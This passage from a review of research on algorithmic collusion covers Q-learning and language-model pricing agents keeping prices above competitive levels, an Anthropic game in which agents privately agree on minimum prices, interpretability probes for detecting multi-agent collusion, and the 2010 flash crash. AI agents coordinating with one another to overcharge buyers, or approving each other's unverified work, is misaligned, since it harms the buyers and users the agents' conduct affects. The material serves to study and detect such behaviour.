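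Training does contribute something, since trained pairs returned to their starting prices 99 per cent of the time, while pairs of random tables did so only 70 per cent of the time and took nearly three times as long. The table was also large enough to hold a proper punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand in the same 225 by 15 format, and both worked. They also matched the trained agents with an opponent that cooperates until someone undercuts it and then charges the competitive price for ever. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut it.

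The last test was whether undercutting is profitable. A price cut lasting one round was not profitable in 92 per cent of pairs, in line with the earlier result. On average it gained the agent 0.035 immediately and cost it 0.208 later. But an agent need not return to its old behaviour after one round. If the partner's table is fixed, one can calculate the agent's best price in every state, taking into account how the partner will react. An agent that followed this plan would earn 17.5 per cent more on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already earning as much as they could against their partner, and only one pair consisted of two such agents.

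This appears to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half of their sessions ended with both algorithms playing a best response along the path they followed, and that the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier calculation let an agent change one step and then assumed it would return to its learned strategy. Their reading seems plausible, because Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, and holding the later strategy fixed produces such a system. A full best response requires choosing the best price in every state, which makes the equations non-linear.

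Part of the 17.5 per cent comes from the training procedure. The main population trained for a fixed two million rounds, with regular restarts. When the researchers retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, but the gain is still far too large to fit the claim that undercutting cannot be profitable.

Both sides agree that the two agents charge a high price when the last prices were their usual ones, and mostly lower prices otherwise. Calvano and colleagues regard the lower prices as punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that these may discourage a simple one-round price cut, but deny that they keep prices high, because a better-planned deviation would be profitable. Their argument is stronger on this point, since the threat of punishment can hardly explain why agents don't make a deviation that would be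 profitable despite it.

Their own explanation is that the agents never try it. As the agents explore less, they visit fewer and fewer states, and their estimates for the other states stay unchanged or rest on a few old observations. Each agent's estimates are then about right for what actually happens but untested for everything else. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare this to a self-confirming equilibrium from game theory, in which players hold mistaken beliefs that their experience never contradicts.

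If so, a larger table should weaken coordination, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. With 50 possible prices instead of 15, the index fell from 0.64 to 0.33, and with 200 it was 0.23. Calvano and colleagues had found a much smaller effect, with algorithms still earning 70 per cent of the possible extra profit when they had 100 prices to choose from. The results are hard to compare because Calvano and colleagues ran their sessions until behaviour was stable, while the later sessions ran for a fixed time.

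### A convention that belongs to the pair

A rule for punishing rivals should also work on a new rival. To test this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each agent with one from a different training run, again with learning off. Over 2,000 random matches, the average index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Even agents whose original pairs had settled on the same price failed to cooperate, with an index of 0.138, because they had no shared way of returning to that price from other states.

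The researchers conclude that the collusion is a convention that a pair keeps, and not a strategy that either agent has. One can see this in the tables. After a disturbance, a single table gives only one seller's next price for each state, which leaves open where the two prices will go. Both tables together determine every later step. In the terms of Halpern and Moses, the pair has distributed knowledge of its own return to high prices, and neither member knows it. (Whether this makes the pair an agent in its own right is a separate question.)

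Calvano and colleagues had tried the same exchange of partners, but let the algorithms keep learning. The extra profit first fell from 85 per cent of the possible gain to about 20 per cent. This is close to the later result, where an index of 0.134 corresponds to a little over a fifth of the extra profit. As the new pairs adapted to each other, profit rose again and settled at a somewhat lower level than before, in less than a tenth of the original training time. When the researchers switched exploration back on, the pairs returned to the original level.

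The two experiments therefore have different implications for a real market. If sellers train their programs in advance and never update them, a new competitor or a change of software should break up the coordination. If the programs keep learning, the coordination breaks up only temporarily, though prices may stay lower for a long time, since the recovery took tens of thousands of rounds, each at live prices. The recovery does not show that the agents brought a general ability to collude from their first pairing to the second.

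### High prices without punishment

Several other mechanisms raise prices without any threat, and most do not even require agents to remember what a rival did.

One reason learning algorithms can settle on high prices is that Q-learning updates only its estimate of what the price just charged will earn. An agent may try a low price when its rival is charging even less, earn little, and then avoid that price long after the rival has changed its own. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared this with algorithms that also update their estimates for every other price, by calculating what each would have earned. Frick explains that prices then typically converge to the competitive level. But the calculation requires some information about demand that an ordinary Q-learning agent doesn't have.

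Agents' errors can also become correlated. Banchio and Mantegazza studied algorithms without memory in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can cooperate (keep its price high) or defect (cut it), and defecting always earns more in a single round. According to a summary by Calvano and colleagues, algorithms that explore little may keep alternating between cooperating and defecting instead of learning to defect. Each algorithm's estimate of what defecting earns adjusts faster than its estimate for cooperating. If both start defecting at about the same time, each learns what defecting earns mainly from rounds in which the other also defects, so its estimate soon falls and it goes back to cooperating. Neither learns what defecting earns against a steady cooperator. With more exploration, they stop switching at the same time and learn to defect.

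A third group of algorithms ignores rivals. Hansen, Misra and Pai gave two sellers the same deterministic learning rule in a market without random variation. As Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) describe in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, the two algorithms' internal records are identical after two rounds, and they charge the same price from the third round on. Each algorithm then in effect tests what happens when both sellers change their prices together, although it has no information that another seller exists.

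Baek and colleagues show that ordinary statistics can have a similar effect. Their sellers fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales, leave out competitors' prices, and charge whatever the line suggests will earn most. They regard this as closer to what firms actually do than Q-learning is. Take a seller without costs whose sales are

2.5 − (own price) + 0.4 × (rival's price)

which is a market that Wu and Zeevi (2026) use as an illustration in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. If both sellers are like this, the competitive price is 2.5/1.6 = 1.56 and the monopoly price 2.5/1.2 = 2.08. The slope that the seller estimates from its own data will be close to

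−1 + 0.4 × (covariance of the two prices) / (variance of its own price)

When the two prices vary independently, the second term vanishes and the estimated slope is correct. When they rise and fall exactly together, the estimate is −0.6. The seller then underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price, because in its data the rival's price rose whenever its own did. With a slope of −0.6, the best price appears to be 2.5/(2 × 0.6) = 2.08, which is the monopoly price.

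The correlation can also arise among the sellers themselves. In the model of Baek and colleagues, sellers first try out random prices independently. If their average prices in this phase are similar and on the same side of the competitive price, they all then move in the same direction, which creates a lasting correlation. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all combinations of starting averages lead to high prices. If both start with the same average, either below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, they end up at the monopoly price once the random variation is small and the process has run long enough. Simulations based on the Greater Boston rental market also produced high prices.

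Wu and Zeevi reach a less alarming conclusion about similar sellers. If all the sellers keep adding independent random variations to their prices, and these variations don't shrink over time, the correlation disappears and prices converge to the competitive level. If the variations shrink too fast, prices can settle anywhere in a range, near the competitive price in one run and near the monopoly price in another. Wu and Zeevi also found that a seller that includes competitors' prices in its model earns more than one that doesn't, so ignoring rivals is a poor way for a firm to profit from high prices. The results are compatible because the sellers of Baek and colleagues stop experimenting after the first phase. Whether real sellers get stuck would then depend on how long they keep experimenting.

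The agents in these last models have even less information about the collective outcome than a Q-learning agent has, because they do not receive the rival's price as an input. Each has a mistaken estimate of its own customers, but only because the other seller behaves in the same way.

### Deep reinforcement learning

It is unclear how far this applies to commercial software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices, and *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. Two algorithms that need a million rounds to reach one would take 114 years if they changed prices every hour.

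Frick used a faster method, soft actor-critic, in the same two-seller market. In this form of deep reinforcement learning, one neural network estimates the value of a price and another chooses prices. A new observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, and the method explores more where its estimates are less certain. After 50,000 rounds, or nearly six years of hourly prices, the algorithms earned on average about 30 per cent of the possible extra profit, ranging from 10 to 60 per cent across 100 runs. This is much less than Q-learning achieves, and less than the 40 per cent that sellers would get by choosing prices at random.

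Frick also repeated the test of a forced one-round price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases, and in those the rival cut its own price for one round and then gradually raised it again. In the remaining cases the gain was usually tiny, typically a few hundredths of a per cent. A cut can also be unprofitable without collusion, because a seller at the competitive price has nothing to gain from changing it. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, the share of unprofitable cuts was 41 per cent. Stronger evidence of collusion is that successful pairs combined high prices with a retaliatory cut. Frick did not pair the agents with new rivals, but suggests this for future work, so it is not known whether they would behave the same way.

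The outcome depends heavily on the learning method. With proximal policy optimisation, another popular method, Frick's algorithms gained more than 80 per cent of the possible extra profit in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A competitor could easily have exploited them, but the other algorithm had not learned to.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, trained deep-learning agents to bid for four power generators on a simulated grid. They chose three situations with high prices and made one generator bid competitively in each. In two of them, other generators lowered their bids, which reduced that generator's profit, and later returned to their earlier behaviour. In the third, the other generators did not respond this way, and the researchers attribute the high prices there to bottlenecks in the grid, which leave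 some customers with few suppliers.

They then retrained the agents with very little memory or weight on future rewards. The punishment disappeared in the two situations where it had appeared, but bids did not fall consistently. So even where agents do retaliate, this may not be the main reason for the high price. However, the networks that evaluated bids during training could use information about the whole market, so the agents did not learn as independently as competing firms would.

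### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied how stations' margins, the difference between price and cost, changed as pricing software spread. According to Frick, margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors also adopted the software, but did not change significantly at stations that were alone in using it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) likewise reports that in local markets with just two firms, margins rose only after both had adopted it. The increase therefore seems to come from several programs interacting, rather than from the software simply setting higher prices wherever it is installed.

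The field study does not show how the pricing programs interact. The same pattern would appear if the programs punished price cuts, if two particular programs shared a convention, or if two sellers misjudged demand because their prices move together. Calvano and colleagues, who believe that programs learn to punish price cuts, say that field studies of this kind typically cannot identify the mechanism.

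The timing is also ambiguous. Margins rose gradually over about two years, which suggests learning. But stations changed their prices about once an hour, which gives only about 17,500 rounds in two years. Q-learning needs far more, and Frick's algorithms had about three times as many. The software may learn faster than either, or it may have been partly trained before the stations installed it. To find out, someone would have to run the actual programs, force one to raise its price and match it with an unfamiliar rival, but firms seldom disclose which software they use.

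## Language-model sellers that can explain their prices

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a seller run by a language model can give reasons for its price, and its training text probably included a lot about cartels, price wars and competition law. Companies have started to use such systems; *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic, and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. When language-model sellers keep prices high together, it is much less obvious that no agent knows about the harm.

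### Two GPT-4 agents and two sets of instructions

Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the two-seller market that earlier researchers had used for Q-learning. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, an agent received its instructions, its cost per unit, a price ceiling, and both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit from the last 100 rounds. Because GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, the agent also wrote down its plans and insights for itself to read in the next round. Nobody gave the agents the demand formula, told them that the competitor was a computer, or suggested that they cooperate. The agents could not exchange messages.

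The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. One version, here called the profit prompt, also told the agent to do nothing that undermined profitability. The other, the undercutting prompt, mentioned risky or aggressive options for gathering data and noted that the cheaper seller usually sells more. The researchers ran each version 21 times and looked at the last 50 rounds of each run. Prices were above the competitive level under both prompts. They were much higher under the profit prompt, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and the sellers' joint profit under that prompt came close to a monopolist's.

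When asked, the agents with the profit prompt consistently answered that a lower price attracts customers. This fact was reportable for both groups on the four grades of knowledge, but the wording of the prompt changed how they acted on it.

Fish and colleagues report that the main findings also hold for the newer GPT-5.2, but other models can behave differently. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same prompts. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, but only 76 per cent of its runs ended above the competitive price and about 5 per cent above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged less than the competitive price.

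### Writing a price war into the plans

The agents may have kept their prices up because they expected a cut to start a price war. Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. By an automatic measure of meaning, 221 of these were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

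An agent's written reasons may not be what moves its price, so the researchers tested whether changing the text changed the price. They picked three of the sentences, such as a warning that drastic price drops could start a price war and erode profits. They returned each of the 42 runs to every round from 2 to 13 and, for each of the two agents, replaced its plans with one of the sentences, deleted its insights and let it set a price again. The new prices were substantially higher than the original ones. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices in the same kind of test, so the effect depends on what the text says and not just on the loss of the old notes.

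This is good evidence that such text can raise prices, but it does not show how much of the original overcharging came from it. The 42 runs contained 25,200 plans, so fewer than one in a hundred mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues therefore call the concern a contributing factor. They also found that agents tended to lower or raise their prices after the rival did the same, though this effect faded over several rounds. This is consistent with reward and punishment, but an agent that just gradually moves its price towards its rival's would produce much the same pattern.

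The wish to avoid a price war was clearly reportable for the agents that wrote it down, and the test shows that it can guide the prices an agent sets. But all three sentences the researchers inserted are about the seller's own profit. An agent can want to avoid a price war without seeing that prices are above the competitive level, because a seller already charging the competitive price also has reason to fear one. An agent that does see that prices are above that level may still not consider that this harms buyers. The same agent can hold these different pieces of knowledge at different grades.

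### Four model families in one market

In the GPT-4 experiment, both sellers ran the same model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes a four-seller market that used inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, each with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. One model ran all four sellers, two models ran two each, or all four models ran one each, for a total of eleven combinations. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The agents had a shortened version of the profit prompt and saw a table of the last 20 rounds. Their only other memory was a plan and an insight of at most 40 words each.

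With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Buyers gain 1.02 per round at the competitive price and 0.36 at the monopoly price. The table shows what happened when one model ran all four sellers. The last two columns give the share of each model's notes that contain the words, counting notes from all the markets it took part in.

| Model | Average price | Share of the possible extra profit | Buyers' gain | Notes with "price war" | Notes with "collude" or "collusion" |
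|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.50 | 4% | 21% |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 0.24 | 26% | 23% |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.86 | 53% | 34% |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0.29 | 4% | 0.1% |

The GPT sellers gained nothing from their high prices, because they charged so much that many buyers left the market. In most runs their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and never settled. Their plans didn't calculate profit and only included a rule to keep prices close to the other sellers' and adjust if the gap grew too large. Buyers did worse than under a monopoly, and nothing in the plans suggests that the agents noticed this.

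Concern about price wars is not associated with high prices here. Claude sellers captured the most profit and rarely mentioned price wars, while DeepSeek sellers mentioned them in more than half of their notes and captured much less. DeepSeek sellers also undercut each other a great deal, so they may have been describing what was happening. The mechanism that Fish and colleagues found in GPT-4 may therefore not be general.

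The notes about collusion look like plain admissions that prices were too high. But DeepSeek agents described their market as tacit collusion both in the runs that settled between 1.6 and 2.2 and in those that settled near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts. If an agent makes the same statement whether it is true or false, the statement is poor evidence that the agent knows. (The count also includes any note that rejects collusion.)

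Gemini agents made a more expensive error. In four of their 20 runs, all four sellers stayed at 3.00, the price they had happened to open with. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave, and had not worked out how much profit they were losing. By the demand formula, each earned 0.034 per round, less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned 0.459, more than thirteen times as much.

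Could they have worked out the competitive price? At first, probably yes. Nobody gave them the demand formula, but prices moved around in the early rounds, and an agent could have estimated from its own sales how buyers react. Claude markets, however, settled on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds. Some 20 rounds later, every row of an agent's table was the same, and one price with one sales figure does not reveal how sensitive buyers are. In this kind of market, the competitive price exceeds cost by

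μ / (1 − q)

where μ measures how different the products seem to buyers and q is one seller's sales. At a price of 1.91, each seller sells 0.213 units. With the true μ of 0.25, this price is far above the competitive level. But the same price and sales would be exactly competitive if μ were 0.72 and the quality of the products 2.17 instead of 2. An agent with only the table cannot tell these markets apart, so the fact that prices are too high goes from derivable to absent unless its short notes have kept the earlier figures. The runaway book price could go the other way, from absent to derivable.

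Garra's experiments suggest that agents can nevertheless act on the idea of overcharging. A warning added to the agents' instructions reduced pricing above the competitive level but did not eliminate it. However, an agent can lower its price as a precaution without knowing the competitive level.

### Who sets the price and who gains

When the models were mixed, the final price depended heavily on the sellers' opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped changing theirs. Gemini started and stopped highest, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher price. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92 per cent of the possible extra profit, more than either model did alone. With all four models in the market, sellers captured only 2 per cent, and half of the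 runs ended near the competitive price. Each combination had only 20 runs, so some of the differences between mixtures may be due to chance.

DeepSeek sellers benefited more than Gemini sellers from the prices Gemini set. When two of each competed, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek 87 per cent of the possible extra profit per seller and Gemini 59 per cent. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The instructions did not identify the models running the other firms, so an agent had little basis for predicting how the gains would be divided.

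The sellers also retaliated less as time went on. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next round more than half the time. Later, Gemini did so in 22 per cent of cases, Claude in 18 and DeepSeek in 31. An agent that still held its price to avoid a price war was therefore relying on an expectation of retaliation that was reasonable early on but much less so later. By holding its price, it also missed the chance to find this out, much like the Q-learning agents that never tried a better-planned price cut.

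*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reports that an agent's stated reasons can match its pricing while the market outcome stays collusive, so checking whether an agent is honest about its reasons does not solve the problem.

### Patience, data and an unfamiliar rival

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers in other ways. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons in text before it answers, and were told how far ahead to look. Two patient agents, told to look far ahead, priced about 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one agent was patient and the other was told to consider only the present, and to 7 per cent when the agents had unequal access to the competitor's past prices. A difference in size between the two models hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed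 the larger one. Three patient sellers reached 36 per cent, but four reached 11 per cent and five reached 3 per cent.

Two agents that cared only about the present ended up charging roughly the competitive price. This model could therefore find that price by trial and error from the information in the market, which suggests that a patient agent could have derived it too. This result does not show that a patient agent had the competitive price in mind while charging more. Patient agents often explained their prices as a way to avoid a destructive price war, but Keppo and colleagues treat these explanations as only suggestive and say their experiments do not identify the mechanism.

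Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient language model with a Q-learning agent. Prices were 2 per cent above the competitive level when the Q-learning agent's table was frozen and 8 per cent above it when the agent kept learning. The two did not sustain coordination within 1,000 rounds in either case. Keppo and colleagues think that the Q-learning agent cannot interpret the other's high prices as an invitation to cooperate. That may be right, but 1,000 rounds is also very few for an algorithm that needed hundreds of thousands in earlier experiments.

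The language model was as patient in this pairing as in the others, and presumably about as inclined to avoid a price war, but prices stayed low because it lacked a suitable partner. Keeping the market price high depends on how the rival responds as well as on an agent's own reasons for charging a high price, and an agent that has just met its rival cannot know how that rival will respond.

### Sellers that agree openly

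*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight agents. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

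These agents understood that they were charging more than they would under competition, because a minimum price is only worth agreeing on if prices would otherwise fall below it. They could also report this, since they told each other about it without being asked. However, the message that Anthropic quotes contains nothing about buyers.

The agents also colluded without a direct channel, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. It is harder to tell whether these agents understood what they were doing, because Anthropic reports their prices but not their reasons. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices without any coordination. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. The matching prices may partly reflect this tendency, as when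 every Gemini seller opened at 3.00.

One could interrupt such agents in the middle of a run and ask what the price would be under competition, and who is worse off at the present one. Most language models would probably answer that buyers are. Even agents that never mention the harm to buyers may well be able to report it in general terms, though they would need demand figures that they may not have to calculate the amount. However, the question itself draws attention to the buyers. An agent may work out the answer only because it was asked, in which case it could have derived the harm earlier but did not consider it when setting prices.

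### What internal probes add

Probes avoid this problem, because a researcher can read an agent's activations without asking it anything. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from one agent to a group. In the training examples, a committee of four agents votes between two options. In some runs, the researchers tell two of the agents to steer the vote and let them plan in private first. A linear probe then learns to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones.

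A monitor has no advance information about which agents are colluding, so the researchers combine the scores of the whole group. One method takes the highest score, and another takes the gap between the two highest and the two lowest. A third ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are. Comparing agents this way can reveal a relationship that would not show up in any one agent's score.

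The researchers measured each method by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case of collusion higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best methods were nearly perfect on some new tests of instructed collusion. On six other kinds of task, including code review and stock recommendations, the average over all methods ranged from 0.64 to 0.87, depending on the model. But with false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the best method caught only 38 per cent of the collusion in these tasks, even for Llama-3.1-70B, the model on which detection worked best.

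All of these agents colluded because somebody had told them to. Each knew about the plan and had a reason to conceal it, and a probe can detect either. Sellers that drift into high prices may have no plan and nothing to conceal, so the results do not show what probes would find in tacit collusion.

Rose and colleagues did test their probes on collusion that nobody had requested, in a setting where two agents check each other's work over ten rounds. A fault cuts their messages short, so neither can verify what the other has done, but they sometimes approve it anyway. This happened in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents put the coordination into words in only two of those. Three of the five probe methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. The researchers also cannot say whether the agents were colluding deliberately or just judging badly, so there may have been no deliberate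 collusion to detect.

None of these tests involved a pricing market. A researcher could train a probe to tell rounds with competitive prices from rounds with higher ones, but would need to vary costs and demand so that the same price is competitive in one market and far too high in another. In a single market the competitive price never changes, so the probe could succeed just by detecting the current price, which the agent already has. Buyers' losses and the expectation of a price war would each need a separate probe. Outsiders cannot read GPT-4's activations, but they could do all this with an open model such as DeepSeek-R1. If a probe showed that an agent represents the harm to buyers, the next step would be to alter that part of its activations and see whether the price changes, as Fish and colleagues did with sentences in the plans.

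## Flash crashes and other cascades among trading algorithms

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how automated agents can jointly cause a harm that none of them has information about. Most of the programs that traded in it could not answer questions, whereas a language-model seller may well give a sensible answer if asked who loses from its prices. As far as anyone knows, these programs mostly followed fixed rules that people had written, and did not learn. Each rule used only a few numbers, such as the last minute's trading volume or the price of one share.

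### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Each contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis to protect quickly against a fall in the whole market.

The staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes its main passages and adds an analysis of every regular trade in the main E-mini contract.

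Traders were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

At first there were enough buyers, including long-term investors and arbitrageurs. Arbitrageurs buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. They bought E-minis and sold the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, which passed the selling on to the stock market. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long, also bought. According to the regulators, they had accumulated about 3,300 contracts by 2:41.

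Between 2:41 and 2:44 these fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, competing with the fund's program. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, so they quickly resold most of what they bought. By 2:45:13 they were largely passing contracts among themselves. In the next 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by placing more sell orders.

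At 2:45:28 the E-mini was 5.1 per cent below its price at 2:32. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the CME then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Firms that normally stood ready to buy had systems that paused after sudden price moves, and many waited while staff checked what was happening. Meanwhile, falling prices triggered stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price drops to a certain level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent because the only remaining offers to buy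 were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, as CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) reported. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels.

### What each program measured

The fund's program is the easiest to describe because the regulators published its rule. The high-frequency firms keep their programs secret, so one has to infer from their trades what the programs measured.

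| Program | What it measured | What it did | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's sell program | Volume in the last minute | Sold 9% of that volume | The reason volume was rising |
| High-frequency trading | Recent prices, waiting orders, its own holdings | Bought and soon resold | The number of contracts the fund still had to sell |
| Arbitrage | The price gap between two markets | Bought in one and sold in the other | The number of buyers the second market would still have |
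| Stop-loss order | The price of one security | Sold after a set fall | The reason for the fall |
| The CME's safeguard | How far waiting orders could move the E-mini price | Stopped trading for five seconds | The state of other exchanges |

The CME showed everyone the trades and the waiting orders at ten price levels on each side, but not the traders' identities. A fast trader could therefore see heavy selling without knowing that one fund was behind much of it and had tens of thousands of contracts left to sell. Profitable fast trading depends on guessing when a large seller is present, but a trader could have guessed that without predicting that buyers would run out across the whole market.

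High-frequency traders seem to have followed much the same rules in the crash as on other days. Kirilenko and colleagues modelled how these traders' holdings changed each second, based on what they already held and recent price moves. On the three previous days, the traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one step than in a second when it didn't change, and sold off about 0.5 per cent of their holdings every second. During the fall, only one coefficient in the model changed significantly. This suggests that the programs had no special response to a crash, though we can't learn everything a program computes from a statistical pattern.

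Trading volume was a poor basis for setting the program's selling rate because volume includes every resale. At the average volume of the previous three days, a program selling 9 per cent of it would have sold about 530 contracts a minute, and the fund's sale would have taken two hours and twenty minutes instead of about twenty minutes. When the same fund had sold on this scale before, using human traders and programs that also took price and time into account, it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

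If each contract the program sells changes hands h times before it reaches someone who keeps it, the sale adds h to the volume, and the program sells another 0.09 × h contracts in the next minute. If h is 5, that is 0.45 of a contract, and the extra selling dies away. If h is more than about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale. The 0.09 was fixed in the program, but h depended on the fast traders, much as the runaway price of the fly book on Amazon depended on two sellers' pricing factors.

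### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' account starts with the fund's sale, but several market participants told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the sale had not caused the crash. The press named the seller as Waddell & Reed.

The figures support both sides. The 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5 per cent of those traded that day. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the seller the regulators had singled out kept selling until 2:51. It must therefore have sold more contracts while the price was recovering than while it was falling, which is hard to explain if its selling alone drove the price. But no trader had changed its position by as much in a single day that year. The market could also absorb less than the trading volume suggests. The combined position of the high-frequency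 traders rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts, about a twentieth of what the fund wanted to sell.

The sceptics are probably right that the fund's sale was not enough to cause the crash by itself. Around the bottom, accounts that sold and did not buy back were together selling 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute. The fund's program averaged about 2,700 a minute during the fall, so other investors must have sold a lot too, but this doesn't show that the fund's sale was unimportant.

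Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, made it worse but did not cause it. These traders often take the last hundred contracts available at a price just before the price moves. In a calm market, this only makes the price move a few milliseconds sooner. When prices are already falling and buyers are few, it uses up the remaining buy orders faster and leaves slower traders with worse prices. The slower professional intermediaries, called market makers, then got rid of their own holdings about twice as fast as usual. Other researchers can't easily check these results because the account-level data are confidential.

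Later work examined how trading was divided and linked across markets. Ananth Madhavan found in the *Financial Analysts Journal* (2012) that securities whose trading was more fragmented across exchanges tended to fall further. Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen found in *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019) that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down shortly before the steepest part of the fall. Without arbitrageurs, E-mini sellers could no longer reach buyers in the SPY market. On this account, the loss of that link mattered more than the size of the sale.

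In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Sarao knew that his orders were misleading, but he may not have foreseen a crash.

The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton stressed the nervous mood and the shortage of buyers at the time, and wrote that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton 2010, *Crash Cart*). That seems right, because the rival explanations mostly concern different steps in one chain of events, and weakening any of several steps might have made the fall much smaller.

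### How a small fall becomes a large one

A cascade is a chain in which each agent's reaction to a change triggers further reactions that enlarge it. Suppose prices fall by 1 per cent, and this makes enough investors sell to push them down by another 0.8 per cent. That second fall causes a third of 0.64 per cent, and so on. The factor 0.8 is the loop gain, and the total fall is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 per cent

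If the loop gain is 1 or more, the series has no limit. The table shows the total fall as a percentage of the starting price, counting the original 1 per cent as the first step.

| Steps | Gain 0.5 | Gain 0.8 | Gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 57.3 |

With a gain of 1.1, the fall grows until something changes the gain, for example when sellers run out of things to sell, low prices attract new buyers, or an exchange stops trading. When the gain is just below 1, small differences in it have a large effect. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total fall, from 10 per cent to 20 per cent, for the same initial fall.

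The gain depends on facts about many different participants. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives a formula for investors who follow automatic rules for cutting risk:

gain = π × ε × α × (λ/D)

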